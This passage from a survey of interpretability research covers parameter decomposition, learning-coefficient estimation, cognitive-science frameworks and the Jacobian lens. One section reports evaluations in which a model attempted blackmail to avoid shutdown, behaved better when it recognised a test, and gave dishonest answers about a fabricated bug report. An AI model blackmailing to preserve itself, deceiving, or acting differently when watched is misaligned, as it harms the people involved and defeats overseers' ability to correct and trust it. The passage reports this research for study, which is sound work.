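Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A mechanism that has rank above one or spans several layers consists of several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

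SPD defines the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of a subcomponent as the extent to which it resists ablation on input $x$. It is 1 if the output depends on the whole subcomponent and 0 if we can remove any part of it without consequences. For each subcomponent, a small network learns to predict this number from the strength of the activation along $V_c$. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

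$$m_c=g_c(x)+(1-g_c(x))\,r_c,\qquad r_c\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}$$

The mask is always 1 if the importance is 1, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if the importance is 0. Training penalises both changes in the output under these masks and the sum of $|g_c(x)|^p$, where $p$ is a positive power. The predicted importance therefore stays high only on inputs where the network's output depends on the subcomponent. As in APD, another loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

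The random masks rule out decompositions that include invented components which cancel each other out. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1 and computes $y=x$. We could split this weight into three components, $1+5-5$. The first component alone gives the right output, so the other two look unnecessary. But if random masks multiply those two by 0.8 and 0.3, the total weight is $1+4-1.5=3.5$, and the output is wrong. Training would have to either mark both invented components as important, which is penalized, or shrink them to zero. Braun and colleagues had described a more general version of this problem, in which the components are small expert networks unrelated to the original, plus one component that makes up the difference.

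On the network with five features, SPD found the right directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1%. It also succeeded when the researchers inserted a layer that passes its two-dimensional activation on unchanged, a network on which APD had failed. SPD described the inserted layer with two subcomponents, the minimum for a matrix of rank two, although 20 were available.

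The results were less clear for the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. APD had split its output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are nearly always active together, which suggests that a single mechanism writes the whole layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of $k$. But they hadn't known in advance which answer to expect, and when they raised the penalty on causal importance, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. The outputs then matched less well, which is evidence against that split. So even for a network with one hidden layer, the "known answer" partly depended on the method and its settings.

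### Decomposing a small language model

In language, the same word can matter in one place and not in another, a problem that doesn't arise in the toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". An importance function that processes each position separately may have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same value, although the second is probably more relevant to "manager". The paper extended SPD to transformers and applied it to a toy model and a layer of GPT-2 small.

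In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses random masks and also searches for the masks that do the most damage within the limits set by the predicted importance.

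VPD also has a new penalty for subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms. If $S$ is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to

$$S\log_2(1+S)$$

A subcomponent that matters in eight places has a penalty of 25.4. Splitting it in two lowers the total penalty to 18.6 if it consists of two mechanisms that matter in four places each, but raises it to 50.7 if both halves are necessary in all eight places.

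The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. When the researchers repeated the process with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of entries in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

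Its accuracy is more modest. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With all subcomponents switched on, the loss was 2.72, a level the original model had reached after 82% of its training. The loss was 2.84 under random masks (27% of training) and 2.94 with only the important subcomponents switched on (12%). The 12% figure is close to the earlier result for the dictionary of GPT-4's activations, although that dictionary replaced only one layer and the models are too different for a direct comparison. VPD also needed fewer active units than transcoders for a given accuracy when each method had its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, but the transcoders then did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

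The clearest gain is in attention, which researchers usually study one head at a time. Every query and key subcomponent that VPD found in the second layer spanned several heads. One query-key pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, and both members are active on more than 96% of tokens. Removing its query subcomponent strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Another query subcomponent is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there", so the model can detect phrases like "it is" and "there is". This mechanism is crude, because it also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

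### How much of the model does a prediction use?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" and found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

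The six subcomponents don't fully explain the prediction, because the remaining ones also affect it. When Bushnaq and colleagues chose the masks of the remaining subcomponents to do as much damage as possible, the probability fell below 0.0005. Some of these subcomponents presumably suppress other words. A search that took such damage into account kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks then left a probability of 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150. They think that many published circuits have the same problem as the set of six, because researchers tested them by switching off everything else at once.

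This criticism depends on how strict a test should be. About 9,800 subcomponents don't matter at a typical position. Suppose each can shift a word's score by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Random masks would typically change the score by about 0.03, but an adversary who keeps only the subcomponents that raise it would raise it by 4.9. No single subcomponent would matter much, and no real input would produce this combination. The full decomposition also fails a sufficiently hard test of this kind. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's (0 if they are identical) was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, so how strict the test should be remains a matter of judgement.

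The units are also imperfect, since one of the four subcomponents that carry gender responds to both female names and unrelated, often scientific, text. Still, Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which supports the claim that the subcomponents correspond to something the model uses.

Parameter decomposition leaves much of the complexity in place, since 150 subcomponents for one pronoun are too many to keep in mind. It does more to address conceptual opacity, because it replaces the vague notion of a feature with a definition that doesn't depend on human concepts. Under this definition, a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has machinery specifically for that combination.

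### Measuring how much freedom the weights have

Parameter decomposition looks for changes to the weights that make no difference on a given input. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much freedom of this kind the weights have over the whole data distribution. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, describes how the volume of nearly optimal weights around a solution $w^*$ shrinks as we allow less excess loss $e$:

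$$\mathrm{Vol}\{w\ \text{near}\ w^*:\ L(w)-L(w^*)<e\}\ \propto\ e^{\lambda}$$

The formula holds for small $e$, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor that changes slowly. Compare two networks with a single weight each, one with the loss $w^2$ and the other with $w^4$. Both have their minimum at zero, and the volume is simply the width of the interval where the loss stays below $e$:

| Loss | Width at $e=0.0001$ | Width at $e=0.00000001$ | Coefficient |
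|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |

Reducing $e$ by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first width by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/2}=100$ and the second by only $10{,}000^{1/4}=10$. The coefficient therefore also measures description length. If we know that a weight lies between −1 and 1, specifying it precisely enough for $e=0.0001$ takes 6.6 bits for $w^2$ and 3.3 bits for $w^4$. For $e=10^{-8}$, it takes 13.3 and 6.6 bits. A solution with a low coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision.

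If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, like a bowl, the learning coefficient is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have lower coefficients because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose the correct output is always zero and the network multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, so that the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. When both weights are between −1 and 1, the region with a loss below 0.0001 has an area of 0.22. For the bowl $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which also has two weights, the area is only 0.0003.

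The theory also predicts which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Given $n$ training examples, such a learner approximately minimises

$$n\,L(w^*)+\lambda\ln n$$

The first term favours accuracy and the second simplicity. If one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a coefficient 10 lower, the learner selects the simpler one until it has seen about 9,100 examples, then switches to the more accurate one. This may explain why networks sometimes develop new abilities in stages.

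### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start at the trained weights and take many small random steps. The usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), combines a step that lowers the loss on a small batch of data with random noise and a pull back towards the start. Ideally it visits weights with probability proportional to

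$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

where $n\beta$ determines how strongly the sampler favours low loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is the average excess loss at the sampled weights, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\overline{L(w)}-L(w^*)\big)$$

If $n\beta$ is 30 and there is no pull, the average excess loss is 1/60 for $w^2$ and 1/120 for $w^4$. Multiplying by 30 gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4. The procedure takes some care for real networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports running eight separate chains of 4,000 steps and discarding the first 2,500 steps of each to let the sampler settle. The sampling took roughly an hour per training run on a TPU, a chip for machine learning.

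The estimates are hard to check. SGLD uses small batches, so it has no theoretical guarantee of being unbiased, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges. That study compared SGLD with a slower sampler that accepts or rejects each step according to a fixed rule. The two agreed on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, but agreement on one small network is weak evidence about large ones.

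A stricter check uses deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, because mathematicians can calculate their true coefficients. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) found that the best step size varied a lot between these networks, even between networks of similar size, so the estimates may be poor unless researchers tune the sampler for each network. *From Global to Local* (2025) extended the tests to networks with about 100 million weights and found that samplers that adapt their steps to each weight were the most accurate. However, its largest networks used a special class of weights. Tests with more general weights stopped at networks with about 10,000 weights, because calculating the true coefficient becomes infeasible for larger ones.

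There is no comparable way to calculate the right answer for a language model. The estimate also depends heavily on the settings. The regression study used a pull of $\gamma=0.01$, while some work on language models uses 300. With $n\beta=30$, the stronger pull would lower the estimate for $w^2$ from 0.5 to 0.08, and for $w^4$ from 0.25 to 0.001. Comparisons are therefore safest between estimates made with the same settings, such as those from successive stages of one training run. If the trained weights aren't at a minimum, the sampler may find weights with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

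### Stages of training and susceptibilities

Developmental interpretability is based on following the coefficient through training. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide the training of a small language model into five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarises. The model first learns common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns, which may have gaps. In the third stage, attention heads start to attend to the previous token. In the fourth, the model forms induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Hoogland and colleagues couldn't determine what mainly changed in the fifth. The coefficient can therefore indicate when a network's structure changes, but researchers need other methods to identify the change.

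To get more specific information, George Wang and colleagues introduced two refinements in 2024. One restricts the random steps to part of the network, such as a single attention head, and the other measures the loss on only part of the data. They used the refined coefficients to study how attention heads specialise. Braun and colleagues speculate that the first refinement could also improve parameter decomposition. Their own method measures a component's simplicity by its rank, which makes a mechanism look more complicated if the network spreads it over two layers. A coefficient might not depend on how the mechanism is spread across layers.

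Susceptibilities, the subject of *Structural Inference* (2025), connect parts of a network to individual predictions. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) gives the definition for a component $C$, such as an attention head, and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$:

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, $L$ is the average loss, and $\phi_C$ is a quantity that concerns only the component, for example the loss when only that head's weights vary. The covariance is taken over sampled weights near the trained ones. If three samples give $\phi_C$ the values 1, 2 and 3, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then the covariance is −0.067, so the susceptibility is 0.067. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility is how fast the expected value of $\phi_C$ would change if we gave the token slightly more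 weight in the training data. *Embryology of a Language Model* estimates the susceptibilities for each token from four chains of 100 draws.

Researchers can put the susceptibilities in a table with one row for each of many tokens and one column for every head. Singular value decomposition then finds patterns that link groups of tokens to groups of heads. As with dictionary entries, a person still has to work out what the patterns mean. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, earlier work had established the usefulness of susceptibilities only for very small language models.

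*Patterning* (2026) uses the same calculation in reverse to choose training data that should produce a desired structure. In a small language model, reweighting training examples along the second-strongest pattern made the induction circuit form earlier or later, depending on the direction of the change. In a synthetic task about balanced parentheses, the researchers used the coefficients of two algorithms to select which one the network learned. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers predicted the effect of each change before making it.

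They also bear on the theory's most questionable assumption, that ordinary training finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner that considers all possible weights, while real training follows a single path from a random starting point and stops after a limited time. *Patterning* states explicitly that its argument depends on this assumption. The paper's success with the induction circuit fits the assumption but doesn't establish it. If the reweighting mainly gave the model more text with repeated sequences, we would expect induction heads to form earlier even without the theory. The choice between two algorithms for parentheses tests the assumption more directly because it relies on the coefficients themselves, but the task is much simpler than language.

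## Frameworks from cognitive science

Researchers can split a network's weights into components, or measure how much freedom those weights have, without knowing what problem a component helps solve or what the network represents as true. Cognitive scientists have faced similar questions about brains for decades. Interpretability researchers have borrowed three of their frameworks: Marr's levels of analysis, propositional attitudes such as belief and desire, and the global workspace.

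### Marr's levels

David Marr's three levels, which kripken used in the argument about chess programs, are easiest to see on a small task. The table applies them to addition modulo 7, using the definitions in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024).

| Level | What it describes | Addition modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal, as a mapping from inputs to outputs | Return the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 7 |
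| Algorithmic | How the system represents inputs and outputs, and the procedure it follows | Place the numbers on circles, add the angles, compare the result with each candidate |
| Implementational | How a physical or software medium carries this out | Embeddings, attention heads and ReLU neurons with particular weights |

A lookup table with 49 entries would achieve the same goal with a different algorithm. A person turning a dial with seven marks would follow much the same algorithm in a different medium.

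Variables and instructions belong mostly to the algorithmic level. Marr's scheme adds the computational level, at which researchers can work out what a system should compute before they look inside it. Researchers used this level to predict that belief states would form a fractal. The computational level is harder to use for a language model, because "predict the next token" is too general to suggest what to look for. Researchers have to discover more specific tasks, such as keeping lines within a certain width, as they study the model.

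Davies and Khakzar compare most research on deep learning to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained people's actions without reference to mental states. They place saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced the output, in this tradition. Newer methods address the algorithmic level, which Davies and Khakzar divide in two. Semantic interpretation identifies what a network represents, using methods such as probes, sparse dictionaries and searches for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Algorithmic interpretation identifies the operations on those representations, mainly by searching for circuits. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers makes almost the same distinction and notes that "mechanistic interpretability" originally referred only to work on circuits.

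Distinguishing representations from the operations that produce them helps researchers avoid a common mistake. A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, but not which operation produced it, or at which layer. Researchers who trained probes on the language model BERT found surface features of the text in the earliest layers, then grammar, then meaning. Some concluded that BERT processes language in that order, which the probe results alone don't establish.

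Marr's scheme works best when we can describe the algorithm without mentioning its implementation. Software engineers try to keep the two separate, but training doesn't optimize for that separation. The modular addition networks need many ReLU neurons to cancel out each other's distortions. A network with only one of these neurons, with both phases at zero, would score the answer 0 highest for every pair that activates the neuron. The sums that a small network gets wrong therefore depend on the phases of its individual neurons, and nobody could predict them knowing only that the network adds angles.

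It is also unclear whether there are exactly three levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that biologists describe mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in an account of a brain circuit, and ion channels explain the firing itself. Similarly, a boundary head is one step in the account of how a language model breaks lines, and rotating one curve against another is a step in the account of the head. The paper concludes that no level is privileged and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for their purposes. Some descriptions are still better than others by this standard. For example, the flexible alignment maps that matched untrained networks to an algorithm failed to predict correctly when the sentences contained new names.

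### Propositional attitudes

Researchers use "feature" both for a direction in activation space and for the property that direction represents. Philosophers call the direction the vehicle of the representation and the property its content, and Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing the two. According to Chalmers, knowing both is still not enough to understand what a system is doing.

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain, supposing for the sake of argument that it will, or giving it a probability of 0.25, which philosophers call a credence. We mostly explain other people's actions by such attitudes, and Chalmers proposes to interpret AI systems this way too.

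Knowing which features are active doesn't tell us how the concepts combine or what role the resulting proposition plays. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And even if we know that a model represents an earthquake, it may believe that one has occurred or have one as its goal. Steele's experiment with Anna's cup is a milder case, since the model apparently stored the cup's colour without marking whose view it was. Active features for "blue" and "cup" wouldn't tell us whether the model itself believed the cup was blue.

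Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. The reading and the target are both numerical variables. Changing the reading to 70 or the target to 60 switches the heater off, so researchers can't distinguish the two variables by changing them and observing only the heater. Opening a window, however, lowers the reading but leaves the target unchanged. To identify an attitude, researchers therefore have to study what changes a variable as well as what the variable affects.

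Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system. A log for a coding assistant might record that the assistant believes a test is failing, wants the test to pass, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to a certain line being the cause. These would be occurrent attitudes, meaning attitudes active at the time, and Chalmers locates them in the activations. Dispositional attitudes are stored in the weights, much as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A log based only on activations would miss them until they became active.

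The problem resembles one that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a person believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about them. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about behaviour, which are compatible with more interpretations. Someone who takes an umbrella may give rain a probability of 0.25 and value staying dry at 8 units, or give it 0.5 and value staying dry at 4. The expected benefit is 2 units in both cases, so the choice doesn't reveal which is true. Like Lewis, interpretability researchers start with all the physical facts, in their case the weights and activations, but still need a rule for inferring beliefs and desires from them. In the Mess3 experiments, researchers could identify a transformer's credences because they had designed the process that the credences were about.

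Chalmers considers several objections. One is that only a being with a mind can believe anything, and whether AI systems have minds is controversial. Chalmers therefore allows "generalized" attitudes, such as models, goals and probabilities, which even a thermostat can have. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland object that belief and desire are crude everyday categories, and Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to replace them with more precise ones. A third objection is that some representations are more like maps than sentences. A mouse's map of its surroundings can still be right or wrong about the world, so Chalmers counts it too.

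These replies defend the proposal by broadening it, but if a thermostat has goals, it means little to say that a language model has them. The informative claims are about which goals a model has, and Chalmers acknowledges that defining when a system has a given attitude will take work.

### The global workspace and the Jacobian lens

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. They share one limited-capacity channel, the workspace. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the processes, so a person can talk about it, hold it in mind and use it for unfamiliar tasks. Routine processes, such as keeping one's balance, run outside the workspace.

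It isn't obvious what would count as a global workspace in a transformer. Every later layer can read the whole residual stream, so in that sense everything in the stream is already shared. But some of its contents might be used far more widely than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) looked for such contents in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Psychologists often test whether information is in a person's workspace by asking for a report, so the researchers began with representations that the model could put into words.

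Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model says, both immediately and later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate the matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such positions in 1,000 samples of text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that this activation generally disposes the model to say.

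The averaging filters out effects that depend on context. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of two contexts, while a push along another direction raises it by 6 in one and lowers it by 6 in the other. The average effects are 2 and 0, so only the first direction counts as representing "spider" for later use in speech.

Every token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. The limit is necessary because there are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted sums could produce almost any activation.

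### Swapping the contents

The lens selects directions that influence the model's output, so changing them changes its reports, as expected. Researchers also tested whether the same directions carry reasoning that never appears in the output. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space at intermediate layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

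Swaps of intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of answers, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the vector for "spider" to reach the answer, rather than the vector working only because it contains a little of the vector for "8".

Most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space. The researchers derived a direction for each concept without using the lens, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately to compare them. In a further test, they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space representation at its original values.

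| Task | J-space share of the variance | Success with J-space part | Success with remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The first task counts as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and the second if the new answer was the model's most likely answer. The last column suggests that most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space.

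A workspace should also serve many different processes. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when they doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent numbers in a way that doesn't match the vectors for number words.

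### When the swaps have no effect

Workspace theory predicts that changing a model's representation of a passage's language will not affect routine processes. If a program instead stored the language in one variable, changing that variable should affect everything the program does with the language. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language and give "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results were similar for eight passages.

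The contrast is even clearer for the number of characters in a line, because the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku had already shown how a model can use this number to break lines. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of limited width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of the number. The model evidently brings the count into the J-space only when a task requires it, but Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues haven't found the mechanism.

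They also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for the words the model was about to output. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a text. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the vectors were removed over the widest range of layers. Its accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

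This supports the theory only if we can tell which tasks are routine without checking whether they use the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. The results for line breaks are stronger evidence because they come from comparing several uses of the same information.

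### Signs of a workspace in the structure

The theory also has implications for the network's structure. The researchers found meaningful J-space contents only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Before that range, the readings were mostly noise, and after it they matched the token the model was about to produce.

Since these boundaries came from the lens, they could have been artefacts. One test avoided this problem by mixing the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. Neuroscientists call a similar all-or-nothing transition in the brain "ignition".

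The J-space also had limited capacity. Typically about 25 J-lens vectors were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all the words were present after the model had read only the first few. The J-space seems to have been representing the category as a whole.

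The last sign was broadcasting. MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and certain attention heads specialised in copying J-space contents between positions. When the researchers inserted a concept while the model was reading and then asked whether it detected a thought, the model reported the concept 54% of the time. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced this to 9%, but changed the model's most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5% of positions.

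### Is it really a workspace?

Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, welcome the results but list several differences from the brain. They first objected that the study hadn't demonstrated ignition, and their comments led to the experiment with mixed countries. They consider 25 active concepts high compared with the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, though many of the 25 may be aspects of one idea. The brain's workspace also sustains its contents through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, though its layers and generated tokens may partly make up for this.

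In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they consider the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream connects specialised modules, as in the original theory, but the study doesn't establish that such modules exist.

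Their doubts about broadcasting are especially relevant. The lens selects vectors with large average effects on the output, so we should expect them to have unusually strong effects inside the network, even if each works through a different mechanism. The tenfold amplification is therefore weaker evidence for a shared workspace than it seems. The finding about attention heads is better evidence, but it is based on averages, and the heads might copy only parts of the J-space.

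In the collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model.

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness, but Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experiences. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are very uncertain about this. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that there is anything to explain beyond how information is processed.

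### Reading and changing unspoken reasoning

If a model reasons in the J-space, training the model to say certain things when asked should also affect how it reasons when nobody asks. The researchers tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to state relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then giving it tasks without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that an earlier bug report was fabricated, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test, a similar removal reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive. The result is still good evidence that report and reasoning are linked, because the theory predicted it.

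Reading a model's intentions from the J-space is harder. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival" appeared in the J-space, along with "fake" and "fictional". The unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for words suggesting a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and it said that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Recognizing the test therefore helped to prevent blackmail.

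We can't tell from the word "leverage" whether the model was planning blackmail or had merely noticed the opportunity. Chalmers wants a thought log to record this distinction between attitudes. The lens also gives a flat list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how they relate. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, along with the lens's restriction to concepts with single-token names. They also warn that training could make a harmful behaviour so routine that it bypasses the J-space, as the decision to break a line does.

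## New words for concepts that only the machine has

The Jacobian lens can at best return a few related words for a distinction that people have never named. Some researchers therefore respond to conceptual opacity in the most direct way, by looking for distinctions that a network makes and people don't, then naming them or teaching them to people.

### Why familiar words can mislead

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Its example of a concept that only a machine has is the idea behind move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and AlphaGo won, but nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it.

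Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect human and machine concepts to differ even where they seem to match. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the neuron measures what people mean by sentiment. A new label, such as sentiment$_M$ for the machine's version, would remind researchers that they still have to find out where the two concepts differ.

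On this view, interpretability is a problem of communication. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) had made a related point more formally, arguing that people and machines can communicate in symbols only if concepts with the same name have similar meanings. One way to meet this condition is to fix the user's set of symbols and require the model's concepts to align with the user's, as *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) does in its definition of interpretability. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim instead want to add new words, or neologisms, to the vocabulary.

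A useful new word has to be specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. "Doomscroll" is more precise than "vibe", but both are useful. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim compare a complete account of a network's circuits to the word for the chairs, and tests of the network's behaviour alone to "thing". Good words also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This standard is hard to apply in advance, because we only learn whether a word is useful when people try to use it.

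Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that any concept may be describable in existing words, but argue that a long description would be too cumbersome to reuse. This concession weakens the claim in their title. If a paragraph of ordinary English already explains what a network distinguishes, a new word saves time but doesn't supply a missing concept.

They also reject the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts, because systems that outperform people should have concepts less like ours. But better performance doesn't necessarily mean different concepts, since a chess program can beat people just by calculating further ahead. Experiments have to establish whether a system has concepts that people lack.

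### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model with about four billion weights. A new word needs only one new vector, its embedding. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
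2. Put the token into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~concept answer."
3. Pair each request with one response that shows the concept and one that reflects the model's usual behaviour.
4. Adjust the new embedding by gradient descent to favour the response that shows the concept.

In symbols, training solves

$$\min_{E_c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y^{+},y^{-})\big]$$

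where $E_c$ is the new embedding, $x$ is the request, $y^{+}$ shows the concept and $y^{-}$ doesn't. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model works exactly as before on any text that doesn't contain the new word.

The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

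$$\frac{\text{score with the word}-\text{usual score}}{\text{score of the examples}-\text{usual score}}$$

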